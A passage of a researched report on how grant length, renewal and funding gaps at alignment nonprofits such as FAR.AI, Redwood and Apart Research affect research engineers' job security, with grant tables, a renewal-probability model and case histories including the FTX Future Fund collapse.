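# Short philanthropic grants and job security for research engineers at alignment nonprofits

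## What does it mean for an engineer's job to depend on a grant?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than any that exist now. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fund alignment teams from investment and revenue. Nonprofits and university groups do the same kind of work, but they have little to sell and rely mostly on grants. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, writes in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that most organisations on its job board get the bulk of their funding from grants. It also warns prospective grantmakers that people might lose their jobs if a funder does not renew a grant.

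### What research engineers do

A research engineer builds the software, experiments and infrastructure a team needs to test a research idea. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from contributors, who carry out the research. In experimental work, many contributors are engineers.

FAR.AI, an alignment nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies questions such as whether training a language model against a lie detector makes the model honest or just better at evading the detector. To find out, someone has to write the training code, get it running across many graphics processors, build the detector and record the results so that a colleague can repeat the run. In its advert for a *Senior Research Engineer*, FAR.AI asks for expertise in training models, running computing clusters or leading technical projects. The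 pay is $150,000 to $250,000 a year.

When a research engineer leaves halfway through a project, the nonprofit also loses what that engineer knew about the work. FAR.AI, for example, sought someone to build and run the cluster on which its researchers do their experiments. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Infrastructure Engineer* listing describes the post as the "first dedicated infrastructure hire" and the researchers as technically skilled but less knowledgeable about the cluster. If that engineer left after a year, FAR.AI would lose the person who knew why a job fails on one node and not on another. Similarly, the engineer who half-built a testing tool may be the only one who knows what it does not yet do correctly, even if the code is in a repository. A successor can work all this out, but doing so uses up part of the grant period.

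### Who pays

Five sources of money come up again and again:

- Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest: 80,000 Hours, which it also funds, reports that it gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and expected to distribute $20–40 million in 2026 across AI and several other causes.
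- The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, often to individuals; its median AI safety grant was $25,000, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which has data up to 2024.
- Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, offered grants from under $1 million to more than $5 million in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026).
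- Governments contribute too: the UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that Resolution, a new alignment organisation, puts at £30 million and to which OpenAI pledged $7.5 million in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

The number of funders an organisation has matters a good deal to its staff. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Resolution is starting with one funder, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. If a funder withdrew, FAR.AI would have to find part of its budget elsewhere, while Resolution would have to replace nearly all of its funding.

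### From application to payroll

Staff at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, usually find grantees themselves but sometimes hold open calls, according to its *Grantmaking Process*. In one such call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), applicants first sent a 300-word summary, and the funder aimed to decide within roughly two months.

An employee called a grant investigator then reviews the plan, the people and the budget. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, though complex or multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. If senior staff approve the grant, often within a week or two, an outside partner such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation does the legal checks and pays. Their approval is conditional and not legally binding, but over 99.5% of grants that reached this stage have gone through, so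 a nonprofit can more or less plan salaries around it. In 2024, the median wait for payment was 22 days for US nonprofits, 50 for US universities and 76 for universities abroad.

Added up, these figures give a US nonprofit roughly two to four months between the start of an ordinary investigation and money in the bank, and a British university four to six. The process can go faster. Resolution needed six weeks from first conversation to confirmation of its $160 million. It can also follow a fixed calendar, as at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where applicants to the main 2026 round had to apply by 22 April, for recommendations in September and payment by the end of the year. (The fund also makes faster "speculation grants", which most recipients get within a month of approval.)

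Some funders pay a grant all at once, while others pay in instalments that depend on conditions. The Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions* make payments depend on approved milestones and reports, and let the foundation change payment dates. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation's older *Grant Management Overview* warns that a late report will probably mean a late payment. Neither document concerns alignment, but alignment grants can have conditions too. For example, $52 million of Resolution's grant depends on its hiring success and computing needs.

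The grant goes to the organisation, which pays the engineer. Each month, the organisation charges the engineer's salary, plus taxes and insurance, to whichever grant covers the work. An engineer who splits the week between two projects may have half their salary charged to each of two grants with different end dates, and their payslip might not show this.

Coefficient Giving requires no formal written report by default, and the investigator commonly checks in every six months. The termination date is harder for grantees. According to Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, they must have spent or formally committed the money by then, and must return the rest unless the funder agrees to an extension. If a nonprofit budgeted for a new engineer from January but could not fill the post until March, it will have two months of salary left when the grant ends, and must ask at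 least a month before then for permission to use it. Some awards have no termination date, and the grantee can keep spending on the same project until the money runs out.

Renewal is a funder's decision to support the same organisation again when the grant term (the period the grant is meant to cover) ends. Coefficient investigates again as the end date approaches, paying more attention to progress and sometimes requiring less paperwork. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires a new application, tells past grantees that earlier funding does not guarantee more, and changes its recommenders, the people who judge applications, from round to round. An engineer's work can therefore be as good as it was two years earlier but be judged by someone with a different opinion of it.

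### What the money may pay for, and how long it lasts

Restrictions on how a nonprofit may spend a grant can affect an engineer's job security, even when the grant's size stays the same. Core support, also called general support or general operating support, is money an organisation may spend on any part of its work. If a nonprofit with $1 million of core support drops its project on lie detectors, it can move the engineer to another project and keep paying the same salary from the same grant. A restricted grant pays only for a named project or purpose. If the $1 million were restricted to lie detectors, the nonprofit would need either the funder's consent to spend it on the new project or other money for the salary.

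Restricted grants also suit some engineering jobs better than others. Coefficient typically limits indirect expenses (shared costs such as accounting and office space) to 15% of a grant's direct costs at nonprofits and 10% at universities. The salary of an engineer who runs experiments for one project is plainly a direct cost. The salary of an engineer who maintains a cluster for six projects is harder to classify, and the organisation has to divide it among several budgets or find core support for it.

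Runway is the number of months an organisation can pay its costs from money it has or has been promised. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an employee costs about twice their gross salary once taxes, benefits, office space and computing are included. By that rule, an engineer on $200,000 costs $400,000 a year, and ten of them cost $4 million. If their employer has $3 million in the bank and a firm promise of another $1 million, it has twelve months of runway. But if $1 million of that total is a restricted grant for computing time, the organisation may run short of salary money well before then.

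A funding gap is the period between the end of one grant and the start of the next. If one grant ends on 30 June and the next starts on 1 October, the gap is three months, and keeping our $200,000 engineer through it costs about $100,000. Reserves or a fiscal sponsor (an established charity that receives grants for a project without charitable status of its own) may or may not be able to cover that cost.

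### Grant term and employment contract

An engineer's job may end before or after the two-year grant that funds it, because the organisation's grant agreement with the funder is separate from its employment contract with the engineer.

In the United States the usual arrangement is employment at will: the contract has no end date, and either side can end it at almost any time. FAR.AI's senior engineers in the US are full-time employees, and the advert sets no date on which the post ends. People would ordinarily call that a permanent job. But the money behind such a post may stop on a date that the director and the funder both know, and the engineer learns of it only if someone passes it on. (FAR.AI hires staff in other countries through a local employer on its behalf, so their rights to notice depend on local law.)

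British universities tend to put an end date in the contracts of grant-funded staff. Wonkhe's *Research flexibility doesn't have to mean researcher precarity* lists matching posts to grant funding among the reasons universities give for making them fixed-term. Oxford has advertised several such posts, all for researchers rather than engineers by title, though some of the work is much the same. University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security* (2026) describes a post that involves hands-on testing of AI agents for weaknesses. Open Philanthropy funds the post, which ends on 31 December 2027, and any extension depends on funding. Schmidt Sciences funds another post in the same laboratory, advertised as *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security (Early Career Fellowship)* (2026), which lasts 24 months.

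An engineer's contract may not end on the same date as the grant that funds it. In the summer of 2026, Oxford sought a Coefficient-funded research assistant on AI safety. The job description, University of Oxford's *Research Assistant on AI Safety*, offers six months with a possible extension. The August 2026 advert for the same vacancy gives an end date of 1 October 2027, with extension subject to a project review and further funding. An applicant could reasonably have expected either six months or a little over a year, and neither document gives the grant's end date.

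It is not obvious which engineer is more secure. The one at Oxford knows the job's end date and can usually count on a salary until then. The one in Berkeley has no end date and might stay for many years if the employer has several grants, but the employer can also end the job next month.

### The claim

People who worry about this arrangement usually argue that short grants make alignment jobs insecure, and that this insecurity drives engineers to industry, mainly to AI companies. These two claims need separate evidence.

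Supporting the first claim would require knowing how long grants last, how often renewals come late or not at all, and what then happens to the people on the payroll. A short grant that a funder reliably renews might cause little more than paperwork. The second claim is about why people leave. Engineers could find their jobs insecure and stay anyway because they care about the work, or leave for another nonprofit. If an engineer joins an AI company three months before a grant runs out, that is consistent with the claim, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that the company offered more money. Resolution tells applicants that it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms but still won't match the equity (company shares) offered by the leading AI companies.

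There is little direct evidence on alignment engineers for either claim. Much of the available evidence concerns other grant-funded researchers, or nonprofit staff in general, and it applies better to the first claim than to the second. A biologist and a machine-learning engineer may worry about the end of a grant in much the same way, but only the engineer is likely to have an offer from an AI company.

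## How long do grants to alignment nonprofits last?

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it made the grants in the table below, has published a record of two or three sentences for many of them. A typical one describes a grant to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for alignment techniques that would work on both current AI systems and more capable future ones. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, which reproduces the funder's text, gives the amount as $1.25 million "over two years" for general support and mentions an earlier grant in March 2022. The record gives no other information about the grant's term, and many records don't state a term at all.

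### The grant records

The table covers ARC, FAR.AI and Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit that has received Open Philanthropy grants since 2021. It lists grants for core support or research, since these might pay a research engineer.

| Recipient | Awarded | Amount | Stated term | Core or restricted | Months since previous grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood | 2021 (four grants) | $9,420,000 | None | Core | Not given |
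| Redwood | August 2022 | $10,700,000 | 18 months | Core | 8–19 |
| Redwood | 2023 | $5,300,000 | None | Core | 5–16 |
| Redwood | 2025 | $1,100,000 | None | Restricted: work with outside researchers | Not given |
| ARC | November 2022 | $1,250,000 | 2 years | Core | 8 |
| FAR.AI | December 2022 | $625,000 | None | Core | Not given |
| FAR.AI | Two grants, dates not given | $50,000 and $100,000 | None | Restricted: interpretability | Not given |
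| FAR.AI | 2023 | $645,750 | None | Restricted: research projects | Not given |
| FAR.AI | July 2023 | $460,000 | None | Core | 4 |
| FAR.AI | 2024 | $2,400,000 | None | Restricted: research projects | Not given |
| FAR.AI | April 2024 | $2,160,000 | 3 years | Core | 9 |
| FAR.AI | July 2024 | $680,000 | None | Restricted: research projects | 6 |
| FAR.AI | September 2025 | $28,675,000 | 3 years | Restricted: expanding the research team | 5 |

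The last column shows the time from the earlier grant that the funder mentions in the record, as a range where only the year is known. FAR.AI sometimes received other grants in between.

The table contains 14 records, with the four Redwood grants of 2021 combined into one. Four records include a term (18 months, two years, three years and three years), and the median is 30 months. The other ten do not include one.

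FAR.AI also received five grants for an office, events and communications, which would pay few research engineers. Three have terms of two, two and three years. Including all five gives seven records with a term and twelve without, and lowers the median term to two years. With so few grants, one or two more could easily change the median again.

If the public summary of a grant gives no term, the agreement between funder and nonprofit may still set an end date. Or the grant may have no end date, in which case its size compared with the organisation's monthly costs is a better guide to how long the engineers' jobs are funded.

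The larger grants are more likely to have a stated term. About two thirds of the money in the table came with one, but FAR.AI's grant of September 2025 accounts for 45% of the total. Without that grant, the share of money with a stated term falls to about 40%.

### Redwood: core support in large pieces

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood, then a new organization, $9.42 million in core support through four grants in 2021. Its next grant, in August 2022, was for $10.7 million over 18 months, or roughly $7.1 million a year. By the rule of thumb that an employee costs twice their gross salary, that would pay for about 18 people with salaries of $200,000.

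If the 18 months began with the award, they ended in February 2024. But Redwood didn't have to wait until then for more. In 2023 Open Philanthropy added $5.3 million of core support without giving a term. At the earlier rate of spending, this would last about nine months, so the two grants together would have carried the organisation to about November 2024. (Redwood may have had other income, and probably did not spend at a perfectly even rate, so this is only a rough guide.)

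The 2025 grant of $1.1 million instead supports collaborations with researchers outside Redwood, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. The grant may pay for some of a Redwood engineer's time on those projects, but not for unrelated work.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood now runs on a much larger grant, $36 million from Coefficient Giving. At Redwood's 2022 rate of spending, that would last five years. If its costs have doubled since then, which is quite possible given what engineers and computing now cost, it would last two and a half. The table and medians exclude this grant because the figure comes from a news report, not the funder's records.

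### FAR.AI: from small grants to three years

FAR.AI started with much less. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* records $625,000, enough to employ one engineer on $200,000 for about 19 months, or three for six months. FAR.AI also received several small restricted grants in its early years. These included two from Open Philanthropy, $50,000 for interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, and $100,000 for an attempt to design a more interpretable alternative to the transformer, the architecture that leading language models use. In 2023 Open Philanthropy contributed $645,750 to a set of alignment projects, and Good Ventures lists another $460,000 of core support that July. None of these records includes the grant's length.

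It would have been hard to promise anyone a long job with these grants. A $100,000 grant pays for one engineer for three months, and even the larger sum for research projects went towards independent researchers mentored by the alignment researcher Ethan Perez. FAR.AI received two more grants for projects of this type in 2024, one for $2.4 million and another that Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* lists as $680,000.

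FAR.AI received its first long grant for the organisation as a whole in April 2024. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* records $2.16 million over three years, twice the length of Redwood's 2022 grant. The funder revised the amount in July 2025, so the original award may have been larger or smaller. The recorded amount comes to only $720,000 a year, less than the cost of two engineers on $200,000. An organisation can therefore have a long grant and still offer very little job security if the grant covers only a small part of its payroll.

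The September 2025 grant was worth thirteen times as much per year as the 2024 grant. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists it as $28.675 million over three years, or about $9.6 million a year. Its purpose is broad, though it isn't core support. It covers expanding the technical team, starting internships and fellowships, setting up a governance team, and related costs. FAR.AI said in January 2026 that its new funding would let it grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year.

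FAR.AI's grants also end at different times. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* describes a two-year grant for events, awarded in April 2024, and a three-year grant for FAR.AI's shared office in Berkeley. Good Ventures lists another two-year grant for communications. If each term began in the month of the award, the events grant ended in April 2026, the core support ends in April 2027 and the money for the research team ends in September 2028. FAR.AI is unlikely to run out of money on any one of these dates, although the people working on events might have worried about their jobs in spring 2026.

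In the five cases where both months are known, the funder made a new grant four to nine months after the earlier grant it mentions. These intervals are much shorter than the stated terms, so the earlier grants were probably still running when the funder added money for the same purpose or new ones. By September 2028 it will have supported FAR.AI for nearly six years without making a grant longer than three. The length of a single grant is therefore a weak guide to how long a funder will keep supporting an employer, but it shows how much of that support the employer can count on in advance.

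### What the funder offers other applicants

Three organisations are a small sample, and the same funder supported all three more than once. Open Philanthropy has also listed grants across its other causes, from AI governance to farm animal welfare. Of ten such grants, six were for two years, three had no stated term, and one was meant to provide about one year of operating funds. The one-year grant and one of the two-year grants were exit grants, which are final grants that give an organisation time to find other money or close. The ten include one technical AI project at a university, a two-year grant of €786,060 to Friedrich Schiller University Jena for testing AI agents on chemistry problems. Ten grants from one page can't establish an average, but this funder seems to ordinarily choose two years when it states a term.

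In its 2025 call for technical safety research proposals, Open Philanthropy had about $40 million to spend and expected a discrete project to last between six months and two years. A project grant could cover that project's salaries and research expenses. Existing research nonprofits could instead apply for general support, for which the call specified no term. Grants of all types would usually be between $50,000 and $5 million.

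The shortest of these projects would suit an engineer badly. If the funder takes two months to decide, a team with a six-month grant would need to apply for its next one after four months, probably before it had many results to report. A team with a two-year grant could work for 22 months before applying.

A later call for AI governance proposals closed in January 2026. *Request for Proposals*, an AI-written summary on effectivealtruism.org, gives the usual range as $200,000 to $2 million a year for one to two years, with renewal or expansion possible if the project succeeds. The call was mainly for policy work, but it included technical AI governance and listed software engineering among the relevant skills. It could well have funded an engineer who builds tools for checking whether a developer has kept a safety promise.

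### Funders with a yearly or shorter horizon

The Survival and Flourishing Fund holds its main round once a year. If the 2027 dates resemble those of 2026, a nonprofit that receives its money in December will have to apply again about four months later and will hear the outcome five months after that. It may spread the money over more than a year if it has other income. But a nonprofit that depends on this fund for a large part of its payroll can't safely promise salaries much beyond the fund's next decision.

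The Long-Term Future Fund is now closing. EA Funds reports that the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 on average. A grant of that size would cover the full cost of our $200,000 engineer for about five and a half weeks. Many recipients were individuals who could live on much less than such an engineer costs a nonprofit, so their grants lasted longer than this suggests.

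Its successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, will be similar in this respect. It accepts applications at any time and typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, rarely more than $300,000. A grant of $150,000 would pay for the same engineer for four and a half months, and $300,000 for nine. The fund began with about $1 million and is trying to raise more. It aims to provide early-stage projects with their first funding. A project that does well will need a larger funder within the year if it wants to employ engineers at close to market rates.

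### How this compares with US foundations in general

The best figures on ordinary grant length cover nonprofits of every kind, few of which work on AI. *New Attitudes, Old Practices* (Buteau, Marotta and colleagues, 2020) uses data that the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a US research organisation, collected from foundations' grantees over the ten years before the pandemic. In that data, 57% of grants were multi-year (two years or longer), 21% were core support and 12.4% were both.

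Buteau and colleagues found that about 12% of grants were both multi-year and for core support, almost exactly the proportion expected by chance if the two features were unrelated. Foundations that gave core support did not give it for noticeably longer than they gave project money. In a separate survey of nonprofit leaders, 41% said their organizations had received at least one multi-year core grant in the year before the pandemic, but for most of those organizations such grants made up less than a quarter of foundation funding.

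Comparing the alignment records with the 57% is almost useless because most of them don't state a term. Of the 19 records, including FAR.AI's office, events and communications grants, six have a term of two years or more, one (Redwood's $10.7 million grant) has a term of 18 months, and twelve have no stated term. The multi-year share could range from 32%, if all twelve were shorter than two years, to 95%, if they all lasted at least two years.

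The comparison for core support is a little more reliable because every record includes a purpose. Seven of the 19 grants (37%) are for core support, compared with 21% for foundations in general. These three alignment nonprofits seem to have had more freedom than most in how they spent their grants, at least until 2025, when both grants in the table were restricted.

Foundations may have become more generous since the pandemic. *Flexible, Reliable Funding*, from a 2025 survey by Grantmakers for Effective Organizations, reports that 87% of funders give at least some multi-year grants, up from 79% in 2017. A foundation that made one two-year grant and ninety-nine one-year grants would count towards the 87%, so the figure doesn't show that most grants are now long. The median share of a funder's budget that goes to core support rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2025.

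According to the same survey, most grants from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health foundation, are now multi-year, with a median length of two years and a goal of three. FAR.AI's recent grants from Coefficient already meet that goal.

### For whom "one or two years" is right

Project grants generally last one or two years. That matches the AI governance call, most of the technical call's range for a single project, and the 24-month Oxford post that Schmidt Sciences funds. It also matches ARC's 2022 grant and the only Redwood grant with a stated term, which is 18 months. An engineer whose salary comes from one named project should probably assume the funding will last about that long unless the employer says otherwise.

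The description is out of date for FAR.AI's technical team, whose main grant lasts three years. It may also be out of date for Redwood and Resolution. Resolution gave no term when it announced its $160 million, and how long the money lasts will depend on how fast the organisation hires and how much computing it buys. These are also some of the best-funded employers in the field, so an engineer looking for work is more likely to find a job funded by a three-year grant than a simple count of grants would suggest.

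By contrast, small teams that depend on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's yearly round or on a first grant from EA Funds often can't plan more than one year ahead.

Most engineers have less funded time ahead of them than the full grant term, because few of them start work on the day the grant does. At a random point in a two-year grant, the average time left is one year, and in a three-year grant it is eighteen months. ALTER (2026), an Israeli nonprofit, reported in mid-2026 that the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and her team had funding until about the end of 2027, from British government bodies and Open Philanthropy. An engineer who joined the team that summer would have had about a year and a half of secure salary, however long the original grants were.

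## What happens to staff when a renewal is late or refused?

Suppose an engineer joins a nonprofit on the day a grant begins and stays for five years, and the funder has a 90% chance of renewing each time a grant ends. (The 90% is only an illustration.) With one-year grants, the funder makes four renewal decisions in that time. The chance that it renews all four times is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the engineer has about a 34% chance of facing at least one refusal.

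| Grant length | Average time left on a random day | Renewals in five years | Chance of at least one refusal | Chance if longer grants face stricter renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 4 | 34% | 34% |
| 2 years | 12 months | 2 | 19% | 34% |
| 3 years | 18 months | 1 | 10% | 27% |

The last column covers the possibility that funders are choosier when they commit money for longer. In this scenario, a funder deciding once every three years is as likely to stop as one making three yearly decisions, so the chance of renewal falls from 90% to 73% (and to 81% for two-year grants). Over a five-year period, two-year grants then have no advantage over one-year grants. Three-year grants keep a small advantage because the engineer leaves before the second renewal comes up. The earliest refusal would also come at the end of year three instead of year one.

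In the model, renewal decisions are also independent and all have the same odds. Suppose instead that funders always renew nine nonprofits in ten and never renew the tenth. The chance of a refusal is then 10% for any grant length, and a longer grant only postpones it. Reality probably falls between these two cases, because a nonprofit that has won three renewals is more likely to win its next one than a nonprofit that has won none.

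Staff don't always lose their jobs when a renewal is refused, because an employer with several funders may be able to manage without one of them. But the model leaves out late renewals, which can do as much damage as a refusal if the employer has no cash.

Economists have studied interruptions to public research grants, but for alignment nonprofits there are only a few case histories. Most come from the organisations themselves, often while they were fundraising, so they had a reason to stress the danger of a funding gap.

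### Apart Research in 2025

Apart Research runs weekend hackathons where people try AI safety research, then helps the most promising participants turn their projects into papers. Its funding was due to run out in June 2025. In a public appeal, it asked for $954,800 to cover the next 12 months, including $691,200 for eight full-time posts in research management, research engineering and operations. That is an average of $86,400 per post, little more than half the bottom of FAR.AI's pay range for a senior engineer.

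A donor asked in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* how Apart had got into this position. Apart replied that it had been confident of another grant from the Long-Term Future Fund because it had done better than planned with the last one. But the fund was short of money itself, and it rejected Apart's application because of its size. By Apart's account, the application was the second-highest rated of those its assessor handled. Apart said it should have watched its funders' finances more closely and relied less on past results to predict their decisions.

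Apart blamed the last-minute timing largely on funders' slow answers, which it described as normal in the field. It also said it had little contact with Open Philanthropy. One commenter suspected that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support, but Apart said this was wrong. Open Philanthropy had made a few smaller grants, which Apart called pivotal, but had not funded the growth Apart wanted.

Apart had also hired on the assumption that its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024. It said its budget had grown by no more than 50% in a year, but that it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. An earlier copy of the appeal shows Apart had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy. It was now asking for 40% more.

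Apart said it could raise enough for specific research projects but was short of money for its hackathons and training programmes. An engineer on a funded project may therefore have had a more secure job than a colleague who built tools for the whole organisation.

The donor counted 21 days left to raise the money and asked why Apart had no cash reserve. Apart estimated that three months of research and events cost $238,700. By then it had raised $346 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, though it was also collecting money elsewhere. Apart said $120,000 would keep it going with fewer staff and cuts to every programme, and $477,400 would last until the end of the year. It warned that without enough money it would have to disband a team it had spent two and a half years building.

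That didn't happen. By November 2025, Apart Research had run five more hackathons, but it had only about four full-time staff, half the number budgeted for in its appeal. Apart didn't explain the difference in its November post. Staff may have been laid off, resigned or moved to part-time work, or Apart may never have filled some of the positions it budgeted for. In the same post, Apart says it had one paper accepted at the main NeurIPS conference, a leading machine learning venue, and would have had two "but for capacity issues". It was also looking for about $100,000 to hire an engineer to build research prototypes and automate some of the work.

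Around the time of the campaign, Apart Research also announced that its co-founder Esben Kran had become chairman and would be chief executive only until the board found a replacement. Kran was building Seldon, a for-profit company that Apart described as a sister organisation. Apart did not connect the move with its shortage of money in the announcement, so it would be a mistake to count this as a departure caused by the refusal.

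Not all alignment work was short of money that year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that FAR.AI raised its much larger sum in 2025 too. Money was harder to raise for organisations that, like Apart, mainly bring new people into the field.

Arkose, another of these, had to close. It arranged one-on-one calls to help experienced machine-learning professionals move into AI safety research, and spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. Over a year, it applied to all the major funders of such work and several minor ones. The funders gave it little or no feedback. With little funding left, Arkose chose to shut down instead of redesigning its work to suit them. The outcome that Apart feared happened to Arkose's staff, although they worked in outreach, not research engineering.

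### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Apart and Arkose still had funders who could consider another application, but grantees of the FTX Future Fund lost their funder in November 2022. The fund gave away money from the businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It started that February and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had put $132 million into 262 grants and investments, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*.

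On 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the team running the fund announced that they had resigned and that the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments. Grantees counting on unpaid instalments had no notice period. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) describes a Cambridge PhD student in the philosophy of computer science who had to drop out.

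Some grantees had already received their money but were afraid to spend it because FTX's creditors might claim it back. AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which teams try out alignment research, set aside $255,000 against such claims, almost exactly a year's pay for three organisers at the $7,000 a month it budgeted for each. The camp froze a year of salary for its three staff, its operations coordinator had to leave, and the other two ran the next edition as volunteers. The staff affected were organisers and researchers, not engineers. The programme survived and was still raising money for new editions in early 2026, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund matching donations until the end of March.

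Lightcone Infrastructure's work is closer to research engineering. Its staff build and run LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, websites where many alignment researchers publish. Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* reports that the organisation returned about half the money it had received from the Future Fund and spent another 15% on legal fees. Its head spent most of a year's energy on the legal defence.

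Lightcone's annual budget fell from $8 million to $3 million in 2023. Its payroll probably fell by much less, because Lightcone had been spending heavily on a conference venue in Berkeley, whose renovation cost about $6 million in all. Still, in late 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend $3 million over the next 12 months, so its cash would have lasted less than a month without new income.

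The settlement with FTX's estate also reduced Lightcone's later grants. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, helped provide $1.7 million for the settlement. In return, he planned to halve his future donations to Lightcone until the withheld half totalled $1.29 million. Two years after FTX collapsed, a grant from 2022 was still reducing the income of the engineers' employer.

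Open Philanthropy was the obvious place for stranded grantees to turn, but it had less money too. Its co-chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that its available assets lost almost half their value during 2022. The assumption that funders decide independently fails most badly here, because a nonprofit with both funders might have thought it had spread its risk, but both got into difficulty in the same year.

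After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to "longtermist" work, which focuses on the long-run future and includes work on AI risk. In *Some comments on recent FTX related events*, it told many potential grantees to expect a wait of about a month, though it was likely to fund them within three months. It promised to honour existing commitments and to prevent damaging disruption at its core grantees. Engineers at those grantees were therefore fairly safe, while a new group waiting for its first grant might have had to delay hiring. The pause was over by the end of January 2023, about eleven weeks after FTX's bankruptcy.

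Former Future Fund grantees could also apply for replacement money. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy offered no guarantees and warned that its standard would be higher than before, though it would give some weight to stability. It aimed to answer non-urgent applications within six weeks, but might take longer if it was unsure. One commenter asked about organisations that had FTX money but did not want to pay their employees with it, and an Open Philanthropy staff member encouraged them to apply.

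Open Philanthropy eventually gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, separately from its grants to organisations. The collapse clearly forced some people to make new plans. But the grant record doesn't show how many there were, their professions or where they went, so we can't tell from it whether any were research engineers who joined AI companies. The accounts from Apart, Arkose, AI Safety Camp and Lightcone don't describe such a move either.

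### Exit grants

A funder that has decided to stop can also give staff time to prepare. Open Philanthropy gave an exit grant of $582,000 to FABRIC, a nonprofit it had last supported in February 2024. The grant was meant to cover about a year of operating costs, so employees could look for other jobs while still being paid. Apart's staff, by contrast, had a few weeks between the public appeal and the date its funding ran out.

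An exit grant can cover only part of an organisation. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone $2.96 million over two years (*Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023*, 2023). It gave $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 as an exit grant for the rest of Lightcone's work. Colleagues could therefore have had quite different job prospects depending on which work they did. Even the larger part was less secure than it looked, because by late 2024 Lightcone no longer expected any more money from Open Philanthropy.

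Exit grants promised in advance could provide much of the job security that longer grants do. An engineer on one-year grants has an average of six months of funding left. A guaranteed year of exit funding after any refusal would raise that average to 18 months, the same as with three-year grants, and it would never fall below 12. The guarantee would also be fairly cheap, because at a 90% renewal rate the funder would expect to pay for the extra year after only one in ten decisions.

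Open Philanthropy's records describe individual exit grants, not a standing promise to provide them, so an engineer at FABRIC could not have counted on the extra year before the funder agreed to it. An exit grant could also protect the engineers' income without keeping the team together until the work is finished, because someone with a known end date may take the first good offer.

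## Do short grants push engineers into industry, or is it pay?

When an engineer leaves for an AI company near the end of a grant, the cause could be the short grant, the higher pay or both. Career records or a survey of people who left alignment nonprofits might show how much each matters, but nobody seems to have published either. The evidence is mostly personal accounts and job adverts.

### People who blame insecurity

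Some of the most direct testimony comes from a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently from August 2023. Ryan Carey started it in *RyanCarey's Shortform* by suggesting grants of two to five years. S.E. Montgomery, who had lived on grants, replied that job security was a "huge reason" for moving away from grant funding. Montgomery had often heard the same complaint from other grantees and thought even two-year grants would be a huge improvement.

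Montgomery didn't mention a profession or a next employer, so the comment is evidence that insecurity makes some people give up grant funding, but not that it leads engineers to move to AI companies.

Another commenter in RyanCarey's thread, porby, had misjudged how much money was available, applied late and was rejected, and so had to stop doing safety research for a while. Porby wrote that they could have made other arrangements with six months' warning. An exit grant would have solved this problem about as well as a longer grant.

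A third commenter, Larks, compared an at-will job with a one-year contract that the worker must reapply for. On paper the contract gives about 50 more weeks of security, but Larks thought many people prefer the at-will job because they expect it to continue. If so, engineers on FAR.AI's payroll may feel safer than people who apply for grants in their own names, even when both depend on the same funders. Much of the thread is about individual grant applicants, so nonprofit employees may feel more secure than it suggests.

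Experienced people may also turn down nonprofit jobs. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, an essay on Maximilian Schons's website, draws on interviews with senior people in AI assurance, the work of checking that AI systems are safe and perform as their makers claim. It says such people want an employer with at least two years of funding, a job that will look impressive on a CV, and reasonable pay. The essay argues that someone with a family and a mortgage will almost never consider an organisation with less than two years of funding.

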